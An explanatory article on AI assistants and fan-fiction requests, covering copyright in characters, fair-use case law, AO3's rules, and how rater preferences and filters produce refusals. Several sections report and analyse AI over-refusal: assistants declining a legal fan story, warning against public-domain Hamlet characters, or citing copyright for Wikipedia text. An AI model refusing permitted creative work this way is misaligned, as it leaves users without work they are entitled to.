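# AI assistance with fan fiction and other stories about existing characters

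## Fan fiction, copyright in characters, and how an assistant comes to refuse

Fan fiction is fiction by fans that uses the characters or settings of someone else's work, usually without permission or payment. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who make up stories with chatbots, defines it as amateur writing that continues or changes the plots of existing work. Some trace the modern form to the Star Trek fanzines of the late 1960s. The first archive open to every fandom, FanFiction.net, followed in 1998, according to The Link's *Fanfiction x internet x reader*. Writers there and on later sites share their stories for free and get comments and recognition from readers in return.

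Fans now also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write these stories. The assistant sometimes writes the story, sometimes refuses, and sometimes offers one with invented characters instead. The fan seldom learns which rule, if any, led to the response.

Suppose a user asks for a 2,000-word story in which Draco Malfoy and Harry Potter, both adults, open a bookshop. In J. K. Rowling's novels, they are schoolboy enemies who each later marry someone else. Those facts are canon, meaning that the original work establishes them. The bookshop is the fan's addition. If the story makes Draco and Harry a couple, fans call them a pairing, or ship, and blend their names into "Drarry". Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, describe how readers of Archive of Our Own, a large volunteer-run archive, find such stories through tags like "Harry Potter/Draco Malfoy" and "Enemies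 to Lovers". A user prompting an assistant describes the story they want in ordinary sentences, and in more detail than tags allow. The bookshop story copies no sentences from the novels and contains no sex, and nobody plans to sell it.

### Copyright, derivative works and fair use

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, publish and adapt an original work. In the United States it begins when the author fixes the work in a tangible form, such as a page or a file (*Foundation Models and Fair Use*, 2023). It covers expression, which includes the sentences, the detailed plot and any characters drawn distinctly enough to pass one of several tests courts use. It does not cover bare names or ideas, so anyone may write about a boy wizard at boarding school. When copyright ends, the work enters the public domain, which is why anyone may write a sequel to *Pride and Prejudice*.

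A derivative work is one based on an earlier work, such as a sequel, a translation or a film adaptation. US law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to make derivative works, subject to exceptions. The bookshop story is an obvious candidate because it puts two existing characters, with their whole history, into a new plot.

Fair use is the most important of those exceptions. It is a defence that permits some unlicensed uses, and judges weigh four factors case by case:

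- the purpose and character of the use, where it helps if the use is transformative, meaning that it adds a new purpose or character to the original
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the original the use takes, and how important that part is
- the effect on the market for the original

No formula combines the four, so neither a fan nor an assistant can look up the answer in advance.

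The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* covers a separate dispute over whether developers may train models on copyrighted books. When an assistant refuses to write the bookshop story on copyright grounds, the issue is whether the story itself would infringe. Even a model trained only on licensed text could produce an infringing sequel.

### Three places where a refusal can start

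A refusal can come from the model's training, the system prompt, or a moderation filter. Training is the hardest of the three to inspect and needs the longest explanation.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the vendor places before every conversation. A single line in it, such as an instruction to avoid copyrighted characters, could stop the bookshop story, and the vendor could delete that line the next day without retraining the model. Companies that build products on another firm's model also write system prompts, so the same model may write the story in one app and decline it in another. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about the company's published document on how its models should behave, describes a ranking in which the model should follow a higher-authority instruction from OpenAI or a developer over a user's conflicting request.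 Anthropic publishes its system prompts for Claude, but many vendors keep theirs private.

A moderation filter is a separate program that flags or blocks requests or answers, regardless of what the main model would have done. The ChatGPT conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied carry labels from two such programs, OpenAI's moderation tool and Detoxify, and a single flagged turn marks the whole conversation as toxic. The programs only labeled those conversations, but in a product the same kind of program can cut off the answer.

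Some copyright filters compare the answer with stored text and block long runs of matching words. They would let the bookshop story through, since it copies nothing. Others pass the request to a program that refuses on the model's behalf, and these can make serious mistakes. In *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t*, Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the first 100 words of the first Harry Potter novel. With a filter called SHIELD in place, the model refused but named the wrong book, saying that *A Brief History of Time* is under copyright.

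### How ratings turn into refusals

Training on human ratings starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. The developer, usually through a contractor, shows a rater one prompt and two answers, and the rater picks the better answer using detailed written guidelines. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some rating forms offer five or eight grades of preference, but developers commonly reduce these to a choice of A or B.

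The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a number, its reward r, and the standard link between rewards and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying Lambert's book sets out:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives a probability of 0.5. The further A's reward rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the gap in reward from the raters' choices: rA − rB = ln(P/(1 − P)). Suppose A is a refusal of the bookshop request, B is the story, and raters choose the refusal in 70% of pairs. The refusal's reward is then higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) call the formula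 common and successful in reward modeling. But they note that it came from ranking players in games, and that it was unclear why it should work for answers when raters compare only a sparse sample of the possible pairs.

Last, the developer adjusts the assistant itself so that its answers earn higher rewards. This step can turn a moderate preference into a habit. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the assistant near its earlier behaviour. In the idealised mathematics, training multiplies the odds of the refusal against the story by e^(0.85/β), which is about 4,800 when β is 0.1. An assistant that used to write the bookshop story nine times for every refusal would end up writing it about once for every 530 refusals, even though three in ten raters had preferred the story. Real training does not reach this ideal, but it moves the assistant in the same direction.

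The 0.85 figure does not show why the raters chose as they did. As Lambert points out, the winning answer only has to be better than the alternative shown. A rater who saw a refusal next to a bookshop story full of clichés and canon mistakes might have picked the refusal without thinking about copyright. The reward combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities into one number, and the assistant trains on that number alone.

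### What raters' guidelines contain

It would help to know what vendors tell their raters about fictional characters, but no vendor of a commercial assistant appears to have published such guidelines, and the leaks that reporters have described do not include them.

The largest of these came from Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose clients include Google and OpenAI. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reported that the company had left an 83-page safety manual for raters open on the web. Inc. described topics ranging from medical advice and sexual content to break-ins and home-made guns, but did not mention copyright or characters. The manual generally favoured fewer refusals. In its introduction, Surge told raters that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and that anyone who kept marking harmless-looking answers as unsafe might be misreading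 the rules. Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research, though it was last updated only a year before the leak. Another Surge document, covered in Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, listed the sites that workers improving Claude should use or avoid, and did not deal with characters.

Published material from outside the vendors comes closer. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities. One of its test prompts asks for a story identical to *Eat, Pray, Love* with the names changed. The Hustle's *How to measure AI's risky responses* reports that a story with similar themes passes, while a copy with new character names fails. This example doesn't show how to grade fan fiction, which keeps the old names and tells a new story.

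Sharma and colleagues include fan fiction among nine categories of supposed infringement. Working with ten intellectual property lawyers, they built a set of 9,000 prompts across these categories, with a preferred and a rejected answer for each, and trained open models directly on the pairs. Their description of the fan fiction category treats any use of copyrighted characters, settings or plot lines as making a derivative work, even if the result is transformative or non-commercial. But a derivative work can still be fair use, so this does not settle whether a story infringes. One of their sample answers declines to write a new ending in which Hermione unmasks Professor Quirrell, then suggests that the user explore the idea as fan fiction. The lawyers scored the trained model's fan fiction answers at 8.5 out of 10 for being both compliant and helpful. This is a research project, and there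 is no sign that any vendor has adopted its categories, but it shows how a preference dataset approved by specialists can teach a model to refuse the bookshop story.

Outsiders cannot check how closely commercial datasets resemble it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The balance between human and AI raters for the latest models is not public either.

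### From copied text to characters' names

An assistant could refuse the bookshop story without having been trained on any rule about characters. Vendors have good reason to train against copying, since an assistant that reproduces chapters of a novel invites a lawsuit. People who ask for such chapters name the book, the author or the hero. If raters reward refusals of those requests, the reward model's training examples will combine requests for existing text with famous names, and there may be too few examples of one without the other for the model to learn the difference. The bookshop request includes a famous name but doesn't ask for existing text, so a reward model that had linked refusal to the name would score a refusal too highly.

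This is a hypothesis, and no study appears to have tested it on a commercial assistant. OpenAI acknowledges the general mechanism, in which a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. There are also clear cases of over-refusal, where an assistant refuses a request that its own rules, or a reasonable reading of the law, would allow. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded GPT models citing copyright when they declined to repeat Wikipedia text, which anyone may republish with attribution. But those requests were for copied text, so they are weak evidence about names.

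The sample answers from Sharma and colleagues come closer. One withholds a stanza by Shelley, who died in 1822, as strongly protected. Another responds to a plan for a modern *Hamlet* by warning the user against using the play's characters, which no copyright covers. But this project taught caution about fan fiction directly, so the caution need not have spread from elsewhere.

Older evidence suggests otherwise. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024) found that most of the models it tested seldom refused to extract, paraphrase or translate copyrighted text, and refused only slightly more often to repeat it. If models rarely refuse to copy text, caution about copying is unlikely to explain why they refuse fan fiction. A simpler explanation would be a rule against fan fiction in the guidelines or the system prompt.

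To narrow this down, a researcher could send the bookshop request many times with Harry and Draco, then with Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy, then with two invented men. If the assistant also refused Austen's couple, famous names would be triggering the refusals, regardless of copyright. If it refused only Rowling's characters, the cause could still be either a written rule or a learned association.

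### The grounds for refusing a fan fiction request

Copyright is only one of the grounds on which an assistant may refuse fan fiction. There are four that matter most:

- Copyright: the request uses protected characters or settings, or asks for text from the original.
- Sexual content: the story is explicit, or the assistant expects it to become so. The ground applies equally to invented characters.
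- Characters under 18: Harry and Draco are eleven when they meet, and a romance set at their school raises this ground even if the user never mentions age. The bookshop request states that both are adults for this reason.
- Real people: some fans write about actors and musicians, where the worries are defamation, privacy and the use of someone's likeness.

A single request can raise several of these issues at once. A love scene between Harry and Draco in a school dormitory raises copyright, sexual content and age, and a user can't tell from a one-line refusal which of them caused it. A refusal that gives a reason is not much more helpful. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that GPT models also cited the length of the text for some refusals, yet complied with many longer requests, and it casts doubt on whether the stated reason was the real one. To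 find out, a user has to change one thing at a time (the ages, how explicit the scene is, the names) and repeat each version, because the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next.

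## Court rulings on unlicensed stories about existing characters

Whether copyright is a sound reason to refuse to write the bookshop story depends on how judges have treated similar works. No US court appears to have ruled on a free, text-only story by a fan. The closest rulings concern an unlicensed sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*, a retelling of *Gone with the Wind* and a *Star Trek* fan film. In such cases, a judge considers fair use only after finding that the new work copies something protected by copyright.

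### When copyright covers a character

The US Copyright Act does not mention characters. Judges extended protection to them case by case, and lawyers usually begin with *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a dispute over two comedies about feuding fathers. Anne Nichols had written a play, *Abie's Irish Rose*, in which a Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman. She sued over a film, *The Cohens and the Kellys*, which also had a Jewish father and an Irish one, a secret marriage and a reconciliation. Learned Hand (1930) ruled for the studio. He reasoned that any story can be described more and more generally by leaving out incidents, until only an idea remains, and that copyright protection ends somewhere along the way. He added that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

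Hand treated characters the same way. If *Twelfth Night* were still under copyright, a playwright who imitated Malvolio closely enough might infringe, but anyone could write about a vain steward who falls for his mistress. The less an author develops a character, the less of it copyright covers. Nichols's young lovers had few traits beyond being loving and fertile, so she couldn't stop others from writing such a pair. Lawyers often call this the "distinctly delineated" test, although Hand did not use the phrase.

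The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has a more structured test. It comes from a case about Mark Towle, who sold replicas of the Batmobile for about $90,000 each. Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, set three requirements for a character from a comic, a television programme or a film:

- It has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
- It is recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, with consistent traits, though its looks may change.
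- It is especially distinctive and has some unique elements of expression. A stock figure, such as a magician in ordinary magician's clothes, does not qualify.

The Batmobile passed the test, and Towle lost. Harry and Draco would almost certainly pass too, because their main traits stay the same in every book and film, including Harry's scar and history with Voldemort and Draco's sneer and pride in his family's blood. The films strengthen the case for protection, since Ikuta wrote the test for characters that audiences can see and contrasted them with purely literary ones. For a character who exists only in prose, a judge may fall back on Hand's approach. A shopkeeper with two lines in one chapter would probably fail under either approach, so a fan could borrow him freely.

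The test is less predictable than the list suggests. Ikuta cited Eleanor, a Ford Mustang in the *Gone in 60 Seconds* films, as a car that seemed to meet key parts of the standard, since trouble follows whenever the hero tries to steal it. Ten years later, in *Carroll Shelby Licensing, Inc. v. Halicki*, Judge Jeremy Kernodle (2025) wrote for the same court that Eleanor failed all three parts and was closer to a prop than a character. Eleanor's owner petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that three other appeals courts use a different test, according to The Fashion Law's *Can a Car Be a Copyrightable Character?* (2025). The justices declined the case that November, IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Denies Petition Seeking Review of Ninth Circuit’s ‘Gone in 60 Seconds’* (2025) reports. The law professor Charles Duan points out that judges have spent decades separating stock characters from protectable ones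 without settling what a character is.

### Characters partly in the public domain

Copyright can also cover only part of a character. By 2014 the US copyrights in four Sherlock Holmes novels and 46 stories had expired, but those in the last ten stories had not. Leslie Klinger, who was co-editing a book of new Holmes stories, asked a court to declare that he needed no licence. Arthur Conan Doyle's estate argued that Holmes was a complex character whom Doyle had completed only in the late stories, so all of Holmes stayed under copyright until the last story's copyright expired.

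Posner (2014) rejected the estate's argument in *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate*, writing for the Seventh Circuit. Stanford Fair Use's *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd* notes that the estate's theory would have given Holmes 135 years of protection. The ruling let writers use the Holmes of the older stories, provided they left out what the last ten stories had added. The estate's lawyer told the ABA Journal that the estate still had rights in the character's later development, and doubted whether writers could avoid using that development in practice. In 2020 the estate made this argument against the film *Enola Holmes*, claiming that Holmes's warmth came from the late stories, but the case ended without a ruling. The last of the copyrights expired at the end of 2022.

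*Klinger* doesn't help with the bookshop story, because US copyright in the Harry Potter novels will last until 70 years after Rowling's death, so no early version of Harry is free to use. The ruling matters for characters who have appeared in works over many decades, such as Mickey Mouse, whose 1928 version entered the public domain in 2024 while later versions stayed under copyright.

### The sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*

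J. D. Salinger published *The Catcher in the Rye* in 1951 and never authorised anyone to continue it. In May 2009 the Swedish writer Fredrik Colting, as John David California, published *60 Years Later: Coming Through the Rye* in England, with US copies due that September. Its hero, Mr. C, is Holden Caulfield at 76. He leaves a retirement home and wanders around New York, as the teenage Holden did after leaving school. A fictional Salinger has brought him back to kill him, but finds he can't and sets him free. The book was described on its back cover as a marvellous sequel.

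Salinger sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop US publication until a full trial. In *Salinger v. Colting* (2009), Judge Deborah Batts granted it. She found that Holden was developed enough for copyright to cover him, and that the two novels were substantially similar, as were their versions of Holden. Substantial similarity is the degree of likeness in protected expression that a court requires before it finds copying unlawful. Under one version of the test, two works are substantially similar if an ordinary reader would recognise that the new one took its material from the old one.

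Most of her opinion deals with fair use, particularly parody. The Supreme Court had held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", that parody has a strong claim to be transformative because it has to borrow from the work it mocks. Satire aims at society more broadly and needs some other reason to borrow. Colting's lawyers said that he was criticising Holden. They argued that the remarks that charm readers when Holden is 16 sound pathetic when he is 76, and that this was meant to make fans question their hero.

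Batts rejected the parody argument. Salinger had already shown Holden as lonely, absurd and unable to grow up, so the sequel repeated the novel's theme. She also thought Colting's lawyers had come up with the argument after the fact. Before the lawsuit, Colting had called the book a tribute and said he had always wondered what became of Holden, and his publishing company had denied that it was a spoof. In her view, the book was plainly meant to satisfy fans' passion for Holden. Much fan fiction has the same purpose, so this is the most worrying part of the ruling for fans.

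Making Holden 60 years older and putting him in the present day did not make the novel transformative either. Batts explained that a sequel is a derivative work because it adapts the original, and that adaptation alone does not make a work transformative. She gave Colting limited credit for adding a fictional Salinger, but that character appeared on only 40 of 277 pages, and criticizing an author is different from criticizing the author's book. Colting was also selling the novel, so the first factor went against him.

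The second factor favoured Salinger because *Catcher* is fiction. The third favoured him heavily because Colting took far more than he needed to make fun of Salinger. Mr. C wears the red hunting cap, worries about the ducks, says "phony" and "goddam", and has the same sister, brothers and roommate. Several scenes and the narrator's rambling voice also match.

The fourth factor also went against Colting, though only slightly. Batts thought the sequel unlikely to cut sales of *Catcher*, but she found that it and others like it could substantially harm the market for an authorised sequel. Although Salinger had shown no interest in writing one, Batts reasoned that he was entitled to change his mind, and that some authors may write more willingly if they know they can leave a story unfinished.

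Hodes (2009) criticized the ruling in *The Salinger Copyright Case*, arguing that anyone who read Colting's book would see that it was fair use. Public Citizen's *Salinger v. Colting* describes the consumer group's brief for the appeal, in which it argued that Batts had stretched copyright beyond Salinger's expression to his ideas.

Colting won the appeal on a narrower point. Judge Guido Calabresi (2010), in *Salinger v. Colting*, set the injunction aside because Batts had presumed that infringement would do Salinger irreparable harm. Under a 2006 Supreme Court ruling on patents, *eBay v. MercExchange*, a judge must assess the actual harm, weigh the hardship to each side and consider the public interest. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, had helped write a brief against granting injunctions too easily. Its clients included the Organization for Transformative Works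 (OTW), the non-profit that runs Archive of Our Own (AO3) and argues for the legality of fan works.

Calabresi still agreed that Colting would probably lose on fair use, and rejected his claim that the two novels were not similar. He did not decide whether Salinger had a separate copyright in Holden. This omission matters because, according to Publishers Weekly's *J.D. Salinger Estate, Swedish Author Settle Copyright Suit*, copyright experts had noted that Batts was the first judge to protect a literary character from a single work.

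The case never reached trial. In December 2010 Colting agreed to drop the subtitle and not to publish the book in the United States or Canada until *Catcher* enters the public domain. The estate agreed not to sue over editions elsewhere.

### Why *The Wind Done Gone* fared better

Alice Randall's *The Wind Done Gone* (2001) retells *Gone with the Wind* through Cynara, Scarlett O'Hara's half-sister, whose mother is enslaved. SunTrust Bank, the trustee for Margaret Mitchell's estate, sued the publisher, Houghton Mifflin, and won a preliminary injunction. The Eleventh Circuit lifted it, even though the judges agreed that much of the book summarised Mitchell's novel and used her characters, plot and settings.

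The judges in the Randall case counted a work as parody if it aims to comment on or criticise an earlier work by using parts of it in a new artistic work, and they did not require it to be funny. They read Randall's novel as a direct response to Mitchell's treatment of slavery and race. Batts compared the two cases and found no such response in Colting's book. She also quoted Judge Stanley Marcus, who had written separately in the Randall case that the case would have been much harder if Randall had retold the story through one of Mitchell's own characters without criticising its theme. Colting had also imitated Salinger's voice, whereas Randall's prose sounded nothing like Mitchell's.

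The market evidence also differed. Mitchell's estate licensed sequels, but it had not shown that readers would buy Randall's book instead of a licensed sequel. Estates rarely license attacks on the works they own. Mitchell's estate had wanted the novelist Pat Conroy to keep interracial and gay relationships out of a sequel he was discussing with it, and Randall's book contains both.

The Randall case also settled before trial, so no court issued a final judgment on fair use. Calling something a parody does not guarantee a win. In the 1970s a group of underground cartoonists drew Mickey Mouse and his friends having sex and taking drugs, and the Ninth Circuit found that they had infringed Disney's copyrights.

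These rulings suggest that the bookshop story's legal position depends on how its author handles the romance. If Draco has to answer for the slurs he used at school, and the story shows how lightly the novels let him off, its author has a claim somewhat like Randall's. A sweet story about two men shelving books, written because readers enjoy Harry and Draco, would put its author in a position closer to Colting's.

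### A free fan film, and what *Warhol* changed

The best-known ruling on work by fans concerns *Prelude to Axanar*, a short *Star Trek* film that its makers released on YouTube in 2014. They raised more than $1 million from fans, partly to make a full-length film about Garth of Izar, a character from a 1969 episode. Paramount and CBS sued. In January 2017 Judge Gary Klausner ruled that fair use could not protect the project because all four fair use factors weighed against it. He took the makers' efforts to stay faithful to canon, which fans admire, as evidence that they were not commenting on *Star Trek*. He also treated the film as commercial, even though it was free to watch, because its makers stood to gain from the attention and the fundraising.

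The judge left part of the test for substantial similarity to a jury, and the parties settled weeks later. The settlement let the makers finish their story as two 15-minute films. *Paramount v. Axanar* therefore contains a ruling on fair use but no final finding of infringement. It is also a poor guide to how a court would treat a 2,000-word story that costs nothing to make and raises no money.

*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) applies more widely because the Supreme Court decided it. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol later based a set of portraits on the photo. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the portraits to Condé Nast for $10,000 for the cover of a magazine about Prince, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photo a new meaning by portraying Prince as an icon rather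 than a vulnerable young man.

Seven of the nine justices held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. They said that new meaning can count but is not enough by itself. A judge must also consider how far the new use differs in purpose from the original, and weigh that difference against any commercial purpose. Both pictures illustrated magazine articles about Prince. The majority worried that a looser rule would leave little of the owner's right to derivative works, since almost every film adaptation or sequel adds new meaning. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, warned that the ruling would stifle art that builds on earlier art.

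Before *Warhol*, a fan could argue that turning enemies into lovers changes the meaning of the Harry Potter novels, and hope that this settled the first factor. Now the fan also needs a purpose beyond entertaining readers with a story about Harry and Draco. However, the majority considered only the licence to Condé Nast and did not decide whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portraits. Whether a work is fair can therefore depend on how it is used, which matters a good deal for the bookshop story.

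### The bookshop story under the four factors

A user might post the story for free on a site such as AO3, which forbids selling. The story is probably a derivative work, so the user would need to rely on fair use.

The first factor partly favors the story because the user earns nothing from it, but the story may have no purpose apart from entertainment. If the user pays for the assistant that wrote it, a rights holder might still call the use commercial. That question concerns the AI company's liability and is at issue in the authors' suit against OpenAI. The second factor weighs against the story, as it does against nearly all fan fiction, because the novels are creative works.

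The third factor is a closer call than it was for Colting. The story uses the characters' names, personalities and history, but it doesn't copy any scenes, sentences or the narrator's voice. A 2,000-word story about a bookshop would not replace the seven novels, so the fourth factor should favour the user. But judges also consider the market for licensed sequels, and *Harry Potter and the Cursed Child* (2016) is one, with Harry and Draco as adults. They must also ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Fans have already posted hundreds of thousands of Harry Potter stories without any obvious harm to the books or the play.

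If the user sells the same text as an e-book, the first and fourth factors shift against the user. The sale is commercial, and after *Warhol* the first factor will probably weigh against a commercial use with the same purpose as the original unless it has another justification, such as criticism. The e-book also competes for money that readers might spend on an authorised spin-off. The second and third factors don't change, because the text is the same. Demetrious Polychron, for example, sold his own sequel to *The Lord of the Rings*, and in 2023 a federal judge in California ordered him to stop and to destroy his copies.

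In the third version, the user changes the names and setting and removes the magic. Two men who hated each other at boarding school now run a bookshop in Leeds. Assistants often offer this kind of story as a substitute. A court would probably never reach the four fair use factors, because enemies who fall in love are an idea, and under Hand's reasoning anyone can use an idea. Publishers rely on this. E. L. James turned her *Twilight* fan fiction into *Fifty Shades of Grey*, and SenLinYu's *Alchemised* (2025) began as a story about Draco and Hermione.

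Changing the names is not enough by itself. Hand also wrote that a plagiarist can't escape through trivial changes, so an orphan with a scar on his forehead and a murderous dark wizard hunting him is still Harry under a new name. If a judge reached fair use, the third factor would shift most in the user's favour, because the story would take much less, and the fourth would probably shift the same way. The first could become less favourable, because a story that criticises Rowling's Draco loses its point if readers can't tell that he is Draco.

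### Why free fan fiction is still a grey area

Cases about free stories do not reach judgment because neither side has much reason to take them that far. Most fans have too little money to be worth suing, and an owner who sues them is suing loyal customers. Fans face damages of up to $150,000 per work if a court finds wilful infringement, so most take a story down when an owner objects. Many owners never object. J.K. Rowling's agents said in 2004 that she was flattered by fan fiction, as long as it stayed non-commercial.

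The OTW argues that free fan fiction is fair use. Fans add new plots and points of view, often ones the original left out, such as those of gay characters. They make no money from their stories, which do not replace the originals because fan fiction readers tend to have already bought the books.

Rights holders reply that the derivative work right exists to control new stories about existing characters, even those given away for free. In 2010, Diana Gabaldon, who wrote the *Outlander* novels, called fan fiction immoral and illegal. Owners can cite Batts for the point that an author may refuse all sequels, Klausner that free work can still be commercial, and *Warhol* that new meaning is not enough.

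The OTW has the stronger argument about the market, where it has decades of evidence, and the owners have the stronger argument about transformative use, where the Supreme Court has moved towards their position. Which argument would prevail depends on the story and the judge. Calabresi quoted a fellow judge, Pierre Leval, who wrote that the outcome of a fair use case "depends on widely varying perceptions held by different judges." An assistant overstates the law if it tells a user that the free bookshop story is illegal or promises that it is legal.

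### Pastiche in the EU and the UK

European law has an exception that suits fan fiction better. An EU directive allows unlicensed use for caricature, parody or pastiche, although member states are required to provide the exception only for certain online uses, according to Mondaq. On 14 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice defined pastiche in *Pelham II*, a long dispute over a two-second sample of a Kraftwerk track. As Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026) explains, the new work must evoke an existing one while being noticeably different from it, and must use recognisable elements of that work in an artistic or creative dialogue with it, which can be a tribute. Colting's talk of a tribute, which hurt him in New York, might have helped him under this definition. Baud's *Music Sampling and Pastiche* adds that the borrowing has to be open, so a fan who kept Harry and Draco's names would have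 a better claim than one who disguised them. According to *From Sampling to Generative AI* (2026), *Pelham II* may extend to some AI-generated work, though the EU's three-step test, which bars exceptions that interfere with an owner's normal exploitation of a work, will probably limit this. The UK has had its own pastiche exception since 2014, and *Pelham II* does not bind its courts. In 2022 an English judge rejected a pastiche defence for a dinner show that reused the characters of the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*, and held that copyright protected one of them, Del Boy, as a literary work in his own right.

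## Archive of Our Own: its legal position, its customs and its rule on AI-written stories

The OTW has more at stake in the fair use argument than any single fan, because it runs AO3, the largest fan fiction site. AO3 held about 11 million works in July 2023, according to Vulture's *Archive of Our Own Returns After 48-Hour DDoS Attack* (2023). By late October 2026 it held more than 18.82 million in about 83,250 fandoms, according to Bleeding Cool's *Archive of Our Own Could Be Down for the Next 2-4 Weeks* (2026). AO3 sorts stories by fandom, meaning the community of fans around one book, show or band. The site has 12 million users, according to Hassan's *Fan fiction site AO3 returns after security incident*. Unlike most AI vendors, AO3 publishes detailed rules on fan fiction, including which kinds of borrowing need permission.

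### Why fans built their own archive

In 2007 the blogging site LiveJournal suspended hundreds of fan accounts overnight. Fans called this Strikethrough, and Khosla wrote in The Indian Express that it was one reason they set up AO3 the following year. In AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ*, volunteers write that they had repeatedly seen companies welcome fan fiction while they needed users, then ban some kinds once they had them. They add that these bans fell unevenly, because people tended to see a romance between two women as more sexual than the same romance between a man and a woman.

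AO3 has no advertisers and no owner who takes a profit. The OTW has no employees and relies on donations and about 1,000 volunteers, according to Infobae's *Con AO3 caído, lectores copian historias de fanfiction a Google Drive* (2026). Nobody checks stories before they are posted. Volunteers act only on reports, and the committee that handles those reports received 4,560 tickets in March 2026, by AO3's count.

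The archive allows any fictional fan work that is legal to post in the United States, however offensive some readers find it. This includes sexual stories about characters under 18, which the main AI vendors forbid their assistants to write. Authors must label such stories with a warning or a notice that they have chosen not to use warnings. If a story set outside the canon timeline leaves the characters' ages unclear, volunteers assume the author has made them adults.

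### Why AO3 bans money

AO3 bans authors from selling stories, linking to Patreon or Amazon, asking for tips, thanking paying supporters, or mentioning that subscribers elsewhere get chapters a week early. Readers also can't leave comments urging an author to get paid.

The legal reason is that the first fair use factor favors noncommercial use. The OTW can tell a court that no one who built or manages the archive profits from it, as AO3 points out when explaining the policy. That would not settle a case, since the judge in *Paramount v. Axanar* treated a film as commercial even though it was free. The FAQ's answer on fair use is more definite than the case law supports. It quotes the Supreme Court's 1994 description of transformative use and concludes that a fan who significantly reinterprets a work needs no permission. That answer does not mention the 2023 *Warhol* ruling, under which new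 meaning alone is not enough.

The ban also covers original stories, which borrow no characters and infringe nobody's copyright, so the law can't be the only reason for it. For those stories, the ban protects the custom of giving work away in return for comments and "kudos", AO3's version of a like. Felagund and Grundy, in *Fandom Draws the Line*, count the refusal to profit among fandom's key values and describe a lasting fear that rights holders will shut down whole fandoms. The legal danger gives fans a reason to keep the custom, which is also evidence for the OTW's legal argument.

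### Which borrowing needs permission

Fans use a novelist's characters without asking, but they have strict customs about using each other's text. Felagund and Grundy, who help run a Tolkien archive, say that fans ask permission and give credit more carefully than academics do. AO3 has made some of these customs into rules, which match copyright law in some places and differ from it in others.

| What a fan wants to do | AO3's rule | US copyright law |
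|---|---|---|
| Write about a published author's characters | Allowed, even if the author objects | Probably a derivative work, so it depends on fair use |
| Repost another fan's story with credit | Needs that fan's permission | Usually infringes, and credit is no defence |
| Translate another fan's story | Needs that fan's permission | The copyright owner controls translations |
| Swap the names in another fan's story to suit a different pairing | Needs that fan's permission | Probably infringes, because the text is the same |
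| Write a sequel to another fan's story | Allowed without permission | Raises the same fair use question as the first row |
| Post a story without a rating or warning | The author must choose a label, but may choose one that reveals nothing | No bearing on copyright |

AO3 justifies treating translations and sequels differently by saying that a translation is derivative and a fan story is transformative. Under US law, however, a sequel is also a derivative work, as Judge Batts explained in the Salinger case, and it may or may not be transformative as well. AO3's rule makes more sense as a statement of what fans mind, since they object more to someone taking their sentences than to someone using their ideas.

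AO3 also tells fans that they own the copyright in whatever they add. This too depends on the fair use argument, since US law gives no copyright to the parts of a work that use someone else's material unlawfully. Demetrious Polychron, who sold his own sequel to *The Lord of the Rings*, sued Amazon for copying it. The judge dismissed the suit because an unauthorised sequel had no copyright for Amazon to infringe. If a court ruled against free fan fiction, fans could also lose their legal protection against people who repost it.

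Tagging on AO3 is mostly a matter of custom. The site requires only a rating, a warning label, a fandom and a language, but most authors also name the pairing, the plot, the mood and anything that might upset a reader. Volunteers link tags that mean the same thing, and in March 2026 they handled over 613,000 tags, about 1,400 per volunteer. The tags let AO3 host stories that many readers would hate, because those readers can filter them out. An assistant needs such labels less, since the only person who sees the story has just asked for it.

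### Changing the names in order to sell

A fan who wants to sell a story usually has to remove the borrowed characters. *FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a collection of fan stories for testing language models, notes that many fan stories have become commercially successful books after minimal edits such as new names. Fans call such a story "pulled to publish" when the author takes down the free version first. AO3 permits this but forbids authors to leave a shortened version online as an advertisement.

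An assistant that declines to write the bookshop story and offers one about two invented men makes a similar change, but the user may have no use for it. The novelist keeps the plot and most of the prose of a finished story and gains the chance to sell it. A user who wants to post the story for free gains only some protection from a very unlikely lawsuit.

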